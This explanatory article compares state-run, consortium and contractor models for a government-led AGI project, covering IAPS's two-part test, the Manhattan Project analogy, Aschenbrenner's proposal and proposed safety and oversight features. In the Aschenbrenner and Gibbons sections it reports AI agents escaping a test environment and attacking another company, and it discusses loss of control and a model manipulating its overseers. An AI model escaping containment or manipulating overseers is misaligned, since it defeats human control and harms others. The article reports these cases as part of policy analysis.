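# Design options for a government-led AGI project: state-run, public-private and consortium models

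## What makes an AGI project government-led

A government-led AGI project is a programme in which a state, or a group of states, directs the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and takes possession of the result. AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers and officials have proposed projects as different as a state programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, a contract with one company, and a treaty organisation whose member states buy shares. As of late 2026, companies build the frontier models, meaning the most capable current AI models, and no government in the United States or Europe is publicly known to run a frontier project of its own.

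### The basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Developers set these in a training run, a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's answers improve. "Compute" means both these chips and the amount of calculation they deliver. The training run is often the largest single cost of making a model, but the resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without having paid for the training. Much of the argument about who should build AGI is therefore about who holds the weights.

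Papers differ on the capabilities they use as a threshold. In Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), AGI must be able to do essentially all useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025), uses a different target, AIR-10, which is a system that lets leading research teams make progress on algorithms and model designs ten times as fast. Gains from better chips and larger training runs do not count. In principle, judges could test for AIR-10 by blindly comparing ten weeks of work by teams without any AI made after 2022 with one week of work by other teams using the new system. Such a system might well arrive before AGI.

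"Super Intelligence" is a newer source of confusion. President Trump uses the term for AI in general and has threatened to make it mandatory, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. A US body with the phrase in its title is therefore not necessarily building AI or concerned with systems beyond human ability. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump gave to his intelligence director in October, is to reach out to AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. When the Justice Department set up its own task force in November, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that "SI development will continue to be powered by American innovators" (quoted in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently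 We’re Still Doing This*).

### Why governments might take charge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. The eleven forecasters and policy specialists whom IAPS brought together were less confident (34% on average, for AIR-10), but three cited national security as a reason to expect one, particularly if China seemed close to matching the United States. IAPS thinks it plausible that AI could provide decisive military capabilities within a few years of automating AI research.

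The automation of research makes the timing matter. At ten times the usual pace, a decade of progress would take one year, and a rival six months behind would be five years behind at the old pace. This assumes that the speed-up begins at once and lasts, and nobody knows whether it will. But a government that expects it to has a reason to want control before it starts.

If someone steals a project's model weights, the project loses its lead. Forethought expects that more government involvement could improve information security, and one participant at the IAPS workshop thought that private contractors would protect their systems less effectively than government laboratories. Both are opinions without supporting data, and they leave open how much security a government could add to a company's existing defences.

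Cost is a weaker argument for government leadership than it looks, because legislatures have to vote the money. Forethought projects from current trends that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and points out that governments can help a project in ways companies cannot, by promising to buy huge numbers of chips years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental restrictions. But Congress has been reluctant to fund even the Genesis Mission, a much smaller programme led by the US Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers rejected a request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work at roughly $468 million. That cap is less than a two-thousandth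 of the projected $1 trillion. Genesis has other aims than AGI, and Congress might spend very differently if it feared losing a race, but one of the IAPS participants doubted that Washington would ever want to match the frontier companies' spending.

Another risk is loss of control, the possibility that an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Companies in a close race have little room to pause and test. Forethought argues that a project with even a short monopoly could slow down at the dangerous moments, and that pauses of a few months at a time might be hugely valuable. This benefit comes from the monopoly or the lead, so a government project with three close competitors would have as little room to pause as a company.

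Outside the United States and China, the motive for a government-led project is often to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in December 2026 that the two countries had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year (Income Magazine, *Opt giganți industriali europeni s-au angajat la Paris în proiecte*).

Opinion writers disagree about government control of AI. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Some months earlier, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2026) argued that every revolution in information technology brings the same calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. The IAPS participants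 had more practical doubts. Four expected the government to stay in a supporting role, because of a belief in markets or a lack of expertise, and three thought it more likely to acquire a system after someone else had made it.

### A two-part test

"Government-led" could describe anything from a safety inspection to a secret laboratory in the desert, so IAPS drew a line for its forecasters. A project is government-led if the US government does both of the following:

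- it decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops;
- it acquires the final model, and thus decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

IAPS wanted both conditions because a system can cause harm both during training and in use. Neither condition requires officials to do technical work, such as choosing the data or settings for the training run. Formal authority over starting and stopping the run is enough, even if a company carries out the decision. The government must also be free to deploy its own copy of the model as it sees fit, and a power to regulate the company's deployment doesn't meet this condition. The government need not hold the only copy, and not every agency needs access.

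Two hypothetical cases from IAPS show how strict this is. Suppose the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run, and the president can force a halt over safety or security failures. The president never intervenes, and the company trains and deploys its system unhindered. One might think the case fails because the president left the power unused, but unused authority is still authority. It fails because the government never acquires the model. (A power to halt a run is arguably only half of a power to start and stop one. IAPS does not press the point.)

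A law could instead require companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain traits, such as military importance, while giving it no part in training. The government would then have a model but no say over the training run that produced it, so this case would not meet the development part of the definition. Combining this requirement with a power to halt training could meet the definition, even though the company would still belong to its shareholders and employ all the engineers.

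The US government's dealings with AI companies in 2026 similarly fall short of leading a project. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). This gave officials control over release, but not over the decision to train or the model itself. The National Security Agency, which has a key role in a voluntary model-testing programme, wants access to all AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but access for testing carries no authority over training.

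The Pentagon is a customer of several AI companies. It added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and by September it was about to move its classified work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Being able to change suppliers gives it real power, but that is different from directing their training runs. OpenAI's defence contracts also limit how the Pentagon can use its models, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*). A copy of a model supplied on those terms would fail the acquisition condition.

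A yes-or-no test puts very different situations into the same "no". IAPS chose one because its forecasters needed a question with a clear answer, and it acknowledges that the definition is stringent. A company that the government supervises heavily at every step counts as private development, as does a company it doesn't supervise at all. So does a model that the government buys the day after training ends.

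### Five forms

IAPS divides projects that qualify as government-led into five forms, based on who does the work and how the government got its authority. For this purpose, a project runs from the start of the training run, through any later enhancements, until the system reaches the AIR-10 level.

| Form | Who does the work | What settles a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | Two or more laboratories, which the government coordinates in one centralized project | The laboratories may be government-owned or private, and a merger of them also counts |
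| Government laboratory | One government laboratory, from beginning to end | An agency owns most of it, or officials hold most seats in its management or on its board |
| Nationalization midway | A private laboratory begins, a government laboratory finishes | The whole company may move, or only the project team, or only the weights |
| Voluntary contractor | One private laboratory, from beginning to end | The company accepted the initial contract willingly |
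| Legal compulsion | One private laboratory, from beginning to end | The government used a legal power to force the initial contract on the company |

Whether a nationalized project counts as government-led depends on when the state takes over. If the state takes over a company before the decisive project begins, and the project then succeeds, IAPS classifies it as a government laboratory. If the state takes over after the system is complete, the project does not count as government-led. Two workshop participants thought a late takeover more likely, because officials may not realize what a training run is about to produce.

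There is no sharp line between contracting with a company and compelling it. Title I of the Defense Production Act, a US law on industrial mobilisation, lets the president require companies to prioritise existing government contracts. IAPS still classes such a case as voluntary if the company signed the contract willingly, and it treats contracts signed under informal pressure as voluntary too.

Either the government or a contractor may operate a "government laboratory." The US Navy owns and operates the Naval Research Laboratory. The Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private-sector partner operates it, an arrangement known as government-owned, contractor-operated. A state-run project in the strict sense, with government managing the work from beginning to end, resembles the Navy's laboratory.

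### More than one government

All five forms assume a single government, that of the United States. IAPS allows for foreign money and data centres abroad if the main decision-makers are American or an American entity owns the intellectual property, but it has no category for shared authority. Forethought does have one, the international AGI project, which the governments of multiple countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. It compares this with a US-only project, regulated private enterprise and a global project under the United Nations.

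The two-part test also applies to projects involving several governments, with some adjustment. The governments need a voting rule to decide when training starts, and to acquire the model jointly they have to settle who keeps the weights and who may use them. A project could then pass the test for the group even if no single member would pass alone, which is much of the attraction for supporters. Whether a project is international is also separate from which of the five forms it takes. In Forethought's design, for example, several governments vote and one or more companies do the development under contract.

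### Owning, operating, deciding and paying

People often mean different things by "government AI." A state can own a laboratory, operate it, direct its work or pay for it, and it can do any of these without the others. The US government owns Lawrence Livermore, for example, but a contractor operates it. In the Genesis Mission, federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry $2.5 billion in computing, model access and the like, but the research teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets rights to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares, which would give a government a veto when public safety is at risk, and for publicly held nonvoting shares, which would give citizens part of the profits but no control.

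Whether Europe's newest venture, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), counts as government-led depends on whether one looks at its ownership, management, funding or computing capacity. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced it on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of the states will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computing time. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, partly in kind. The states are looking into contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

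Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives frontier models as EFAI's aim and the second quarter of 2027 as its expected start. Libnanews instead emphasizes models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. Under either description, state ownership alone would not make EFAI government-led. The laboratory's management would choose the work, and the founders have not yet set the licences for its models, so the announced plan does not clearly meet either half of the IAPS test.

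Whether a project is government-led depends mainly on who makes the decisions and who possesses the finished model. Who pays is irrelevant. One IAPS participant saw an advantage in a consortium because the government might need to provide only coordination, which would spare Congress a vote on massive spending.

### Four yardsticks

Whether an AGI project is a good idea depends much more on how its design performs than on whether it is government-led. Supporters and critics of a design mostly disagree about four questions: whether rivals can steal the model, how soon it will arrive, who is accountable to whom, and whether a small group can seize control.

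The main theft risk is to the model weights, and it depends on how many people and sites can access them. A design that includes more countries or companies may gain money and talent but be harder to guard, a drawback that Forethought concedes for its own proposal.

There is no agreement on whether it is better to reach AGI sooner or later. A government afraid of a rival wants AGI early. Forethought expects the larger training runs in its plan to make AGI arrive sooner, and accepts this in exchange for developers being able to stop and start when they choose. An arrival date should therefore be given alongside the project's lead over its nearest competitor, because that lead determines how long the project can wait without being overtaken.

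Accountability is about who can demand information, overrule a decision or dismiss the person who made it in the ordinary running of a project. State involvement does not guarantee accountability. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find that when a president regulates through informal deals, as in the June episode with Anthropic, the regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute.

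Those ordinary checks stop working when power becomes concentrated, meaning that a small group has gained control that others can no longer check or reverse. A project's director might report faithfully to a legislature for years and still be able to ignore it once the AI can do the work of the officials, soldiers and engineers whose refusal would otherwise have mattered. How well a design limits this risk depends on the alternative. Forethought thinks that an international project would constrain any one country better than a US-only project would, but would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies do.

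## Direct state control on the model of the Manhattan Project

People who want the state to build AGI directly usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It is an awkward precedent for state control because private companies did much of the work. The best-known AGI plan that borrows from it would give companies an even larger role.

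### How the wartime project worked

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project through its Corps of Engineers, which set up a special district with offices in Manhattan. General Leslie Groves commanded the project and had authority over construction, supplies and security. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* dates the project's real start to his appointment in September 1942, just under three years before the successful test in July 1945.

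The Army owned the main plants but hired others to run them. Du Pont, a chemical company, built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Subsidiaries of Eastman Kodak and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bomb. The project would easily pass the IAPS test for a government-led project, since the Army decided what went ahead and took possession of the bombs. It was much less clearly state-run, because contractors managed so much of the work.

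Groves relied on compartmentalization, the rule that people learn only what their own job requires. Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer wanted his scientists to discuss one another's problems freely.

The money, about $2 billion in all, came out of general headings in the war budget. A handful of congressional leaders learned its purpose in 1944 and steered further funds through without telling their colleagues. Harry Truman, vice president from January 1945, got his briefing only after Roosevelt had died and he was president himself. (His predecessor as vice president, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941, so the office alone did not decide who was told.)

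Groves also had first claim on scarce goods. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) notes that the project's AAA rating put its orders ahead of others and that the project was willing to force homeowners to move.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In "The Project", section IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He argues that this would be the least bad option.

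He thinks security alone might justify state control. If Chinese intelligence made stealing model weights its top priority, a private company probably couldn't stop it. The defences would include harsh vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified material and physical protection of data centres. Only a government can provide some of these.

He also objects to letting a chief executive or a non-profit board command what he expects will at first be the most powerful military weapon. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state. The special governance structures of AI laboratories, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". Like Forethought, he values a lead that leaves room to pause for safety, for instance by delaying the next training run by three months over a worrying result. He considers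 regulation too slow for a period when the situation might change every week.

These arguments make a stronger case that the government will be needed than that it will do the job well. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and he expects the government to act late and clumsily, as it did before 1942. In that period, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his research on chain reactions.

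He describes a joint venture and compares the government's role to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The big cloud companies, the AI laboratories and the government would join forces, with the laboratories agreeing more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would fund the project, and he proposes that the Senate confirm key officials, a deliberate break with the secrecy of the 1940s. In a note he calls the plan "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, because companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one. In IAPS's terms, this is a government-led consortium. He allows that the military might end up employing the researchers but doesn't expect it to.

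His deadline has not passed, and his predictions have a mixed record so far. He thought a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems on its own, would help make the mood in Washington sombre around 2026 or 2027. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Officials have since become more involved, but the laboratories have not merged. When a reporter asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down or face stricter rules, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026).

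### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked it to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the commission's top recommendation. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the idea as a centralized, state-led effort that would coordinate private initiatives, so companies would keep a large role. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams.

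US officials have adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to the security website War on the Rocks. In November of that year, Trump called the Genesis Mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the executive order launching it, CAFE's *Is America really at war over AI?* reports. But Genesis is meant to speed up scientific discovery, and two years after the Commission's report, no programme for acquiring AGI of the kind it recommended is publicly known to exist.

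### What the money would buy

Berg and Ho of the research institute Epoch AI estimated how large such a project could be. They assume that the government starts it and pools the private sector's AI resources, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, which is about $122 billion a year at the economy's 2025 size, and Apollo at about 0.8%, or $244 billion.

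The conversion from dollars to compute goes as follows. Suppose that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, that 80% of this goes on hardware, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. The purchases are then worth

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $780 billion

at 2025 chip prices. At 22 billion operations per second per dollar, this comes to about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. A run of 100 days at 40% of the chips' capacity, using a number format that doubles their speed, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. At the Manhattan Project's share the result would be half as large.

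Berg and Ho check this against a forecast of how many AI chips American buyers would own anyway. Pooled, those chips would equal 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time, and could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for the largest model known when they wrote. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. Berg and Ho think a determined government could supply this, since developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

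Company spending on AI now far exceeds these budgets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. An Apollo-sized project would cost about a quarter of that, and a Manhattan-sized one about an eighth. The comparison is rough because many companies share this spending and most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. A government could still outspend any single developer on training, but to outspend the whole industry it would have to spend well beyond the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

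A government's authority to pool chips might matter more than its money. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. They caution that this may not happen. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and very large runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time regardless of funding. Gaining a year in compute also wouldn't necessarily bring AGI a year sooner.

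### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, comes closest to a working plan for how such a project would operate internally. She assumes the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, possibly by using the Defense Production Act to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. She takes no position on whether this would be wise.

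In her paper, she lists three priorities for officials, although she announces four. First, they should keep assessing how hard it is to make smarter-than-human systems behave as intended (the alignment problem). Second, they should remain free to abandon the race if the evidence suggests that nobody can solve this problem in time. Third, they should plan from the start for what follows success, including how to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence or ending other countries' sovereignty. She concedes that this last task may be impossible, in which case she would put diplomacy first.

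The seven features would turn these priorities into procedures.

**Information escalation.** Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. Officials would have to write the list and choose the tests. She argues that no existing rule or company framework does this precisely enough. For emergencies she would copy CRITIC, the system for rushing urgent intelligence to the president, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Staff who disagreed with their superiors could take the dispute to a panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous. Congress would also need to widen whistleblower law. To be protected at present, a contractor must report a "substantial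 and specific danger", which may be hard to prove before an AI has done anything.

Any member of the project's technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run. One designated person would carry out the order and stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from higher up, and the president could also order a halt. Because saboteurs could abuse this power, a weaker version of the proposal would instead let staff request a pause and get a quick review. The technical team would also have to present a safety case at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a model or using it internally. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptably low. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of its board agreed.

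Congress would have to create an oversight board by statute and give it binding power over large training runs and the internal use of models. The wartime precedent is weak because the Interim Committee of 1945 only advised the president, and its four physicist advisers weren't full members. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing civilian experts as the government does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board: the president nominates up to five, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. Because the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations, her closest model for binding authority is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials would also have to decide who counts as an expert on catastrophic AI risk, a field where qualifications are far less settled than in nuclear safety.

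The project would need separate teams for internal audit and risk monitoring. The audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether the rules worked. The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, though no established method exists for doing so. It would have no part in deciding how to respond, so that people who wanted to proceed could not bias the estimates.

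A geopolitics division outside the development teams, possibly in the Defense Department, would track rivals' progress. If the people building AGI did this themselves, they might exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. The atomic scientists overestimated a rival in good faith. They believed they were racing Germany, but according to *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, the Nazis had decided in 1942 against a Manhattan Project of their own. The division would also write detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of the weights, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

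A verification project at a national laboratory such as Sandia would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty that limits AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched for reactors or for bombs, but forbidden computations leave no physical trace in a data centre. Officials would therefore contract with Nvidia to develop controls built into its chips. Security could be looser than for the main project, which would make it easier to involve other countries.

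The teams would have to plan in advance how much of the project's own research AI systems may take over, and the board would have to approve the limits. If those systems made development 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

The requirement for safety cases is the hardest part of this to follow. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that following her protocols would delay AGI until the science makes this possible. A government that had started the project to beat China would feel strong pressure to lower the standard. Centralization would remove one source of that pressure, since a single project can set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American company will overtake it, but competition from other countries would remain.

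### Gibbons's critique

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks, that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier company can likewise release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful for showing the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors and, in her view, face few consequences for departing from their stated missions.

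Gibbons's other main argument is that surety, the Pentagon's term for a weapon being safe, secure and under positive control, looks much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. Governments guard each warhead, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their models quickly and widely. The Hugging Face attack also showed that agents can escape even when their developer intends to contain them.

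Aschenbrenner starts from nearly the same worry about chief executives and favors a government project, whereas Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that apply to every developer. Her point about surety supports a state project only in part. The state would not need to sell its model, so it would face no commercial pressure to distribute it, but capable agents would be just as hard to contain in a government laboratory.

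The best reply to her is that one can borrow selectively from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, finds that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives a good example. In 1942 physicists asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations until they were satisfied that it could not. That way of handling a frightening hypothesis can be used for software as well as bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse, however, thinks the project accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere, partly because it overestimated its rivals. Her own plan also borrows selectively, taking an alert system from the intelligence agencies and an appointment procedure from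 nuclear safety. This reply supports borrowing particular lessons, but it does not show that the wartime project as a whole is a good template for AGI.

### What carries over to AI

Priority access to resources is the feature of the Manhattan Project that would carry over best to an AGI project. The Defense Production Act could give the project priority for chips and generators, roughly as the AAA rating gave the Manhattan Project priority for its supplies. Berg and Ho find that much of the gain would come from pooling compute.

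An AGI project could copy some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy by screening its staff, isolating its site and limiting its newest methods to a few people. But someone who stole the model's weights would need only enough chips to run them, while a spy who copied a bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Much of the knowledge behind AI is also already public. According to The National Interest (2025), the bomb grew out of decades of open science, shared with allies such as Britain, so a government that closed off AI research too early might slow its own project. The budget would be even harder to hide, since the project would need more electricity than New York.

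The bomb was also a single end product. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude weapon changes its strategic position, while the strategic value of AI rises continuously. An AGI project may have no equivalent of the July 1945 test, which settled whether the bomb worked. A government that acquired one model would soon have to decide whether to train the next, and its emergency powers might last as long as the competition did.

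Atomic bombs also had no commercial market. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees political economy as the main difference between the Manhattan Project and AI, and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the project would not have caused a stock market crash. Taking chips away from today's AI industry would hurt investors and leave paying customers without a service. Aschenbrenner argues that civilian uses would flourish once the initial danger had passed, as they did with jet aircraft, but AI already has civilian customers, who would have to wait until then.

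No company had a bomb programme in 1942, so Groves could choose his contractors and give them new plants to run. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* article, contrasts nuclear weapons, which states developed, with AI, which mostly private companies are developing. Those companies already have the researchers, the data centres and the best models, so a government laboratory that started without them would begin far behind. Even a project under direct state control would therefore first have to hire, merge or take over those companies.

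## Hosting the project at national laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, three of which maintain nuclear weapons and run supercomputers on classified networks. An AGI project housed there would start with guarded sites, staff with security clearances and an established way of paying outsiders to do secret work. It is much less clear that the project would have enough chips or AI researchers.

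### How a contractor-operated laboratory works

Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated, an arrangement that goes back to wartime sites such as Los Alamos. Federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. At a contractor-operated site, the government owns the land, buildings and main equipment, and hires an operator under a "management and operating" contract. Oak Ridge's operator is UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation.

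The scientists work for the operator and are not civil servants, so the federal pay scale doesn't apply to them, though the department limits which salary costs it will reimburse. If another operator wins the contract, most of the staff keep their jobs and transfer to the new employer.

The contract sets the scope of the work, the operator's term, the fee, and the rules on safety, security and intellectual property. The department pays the fee in addition to reimbursing the operator's allowable costs. The initial term is often five years, with extensions for good performance.

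Congress funds particular programmes, and officials in Washington authorise the work that each laboratory does with the money. The laboratory's director then decides whom to assign and how to proceed. A federal office at the site oversees the operator, and the department grades the operator every year, which affects its fee and its chance of an extension. The department's inspector general and Congress's auditors can examine the accounts. Under these rules, officials could order a training run to start or stop without managing the engineers themselves, which is enough to meet the first half of the IAPS test.

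Anyone who handles nuclear secrets needs a clearance, called Q for the most sensitive material and L for a lower level. Investigators check the applicant's background, and the Department of Energy, not the laboratory's operator, decides whether to grant the clearance. Cleared staff may see only the information they need for their jobs. Classified networks have no connection to the internet, and staff follow controlled procedures to move data on or off them. A project could keep its model weights on such a network and let researchers use the model only from terminals inside a guarded building.

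Separating national security systems from business networks is worthwhile. When hackers got into many federal agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, the Department of Energy found the malware on its business networks but reported none in its national security functions. But the separation slows people down, because they can't simply download a new software tool. And clearances normally require US citizenship, which many people who build frontier models don't have.

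### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a laboratory-based AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI. It requires the energy secretary to build and operate an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. The platform must also include AI agents and foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for particular scientific fields. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies.

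The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, and the department published a list of 26 on 12 February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). It had until day 270, in August, to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. FedScoop reports that the department has since unveiled the platform and that the laboratories have prepared hundreds of datasets for use with AI, though Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs Genesis, says a huge amount of that work remains.

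Most of the first year's visible output is research grants. Gil told Axios that the call drew more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as the Department of Energy's next largest call (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). The department had chosen 297 projects by October (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

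Some of the work already relies on company models. Researchers at Oak Ridge connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes variations on existing code, to their Frontier supercomputer to speed up scientific software. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said that jobs that might have taken months or even years took days (MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). Experts still have to test the resulting code. Ten laboratories also contributed to Genesis Agent Skills, a free software package that gives AI coding tools specialised scientific guidance (*DOE Introduces Advanced Coding Assistants to Accelerate Scientific Research*). These products are useful, but they help scientists use AI that someone else has trained, and the results don't include a general-purpose frontier model.

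The Genesis Mission's goals don't include an AGI project. Gil wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. He also wants quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 newly trained scientists and engineers, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The programme's funding and legal basis are insecure. The order makes its instructions subject to available appropriations in seven places, and the next president could revoke it, which is presumably why Gil wants Congress to write Genesis into law. The $5 billion in federal commitments comes from about 15 agencies. In late November the laboratories were running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December. Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission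 Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Genesis therefore fails the two-part test as an AGI project, for reasons that differ by model. If a laboratory trains a scientific model on its own machine, officials can control the training run, but the government acquires the model only if its rights to use the teams' inventions let it deploy a copy as it likes. The government neither controls the training of AlphaEvolve nor acquires the model, because Google decides how to train it and supplies it as a tool. The Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* proposes adding a consortium of companies to Genesis, partly to gain the industrial capacity the laboratories lack.

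### Chips, power and pay

Electrical power gives a rough measure of that shortage. El Capitan, a machine for nuclear weapons work at Lawrence Livermore, topped the standard ranking of supercomputers in 2025 and draws about 30 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the largest private AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026, more than 30 times as much. The comparison is only rough because El Capitan's designers built it for high-precision simulation and newer AI chips do more computing per watt.

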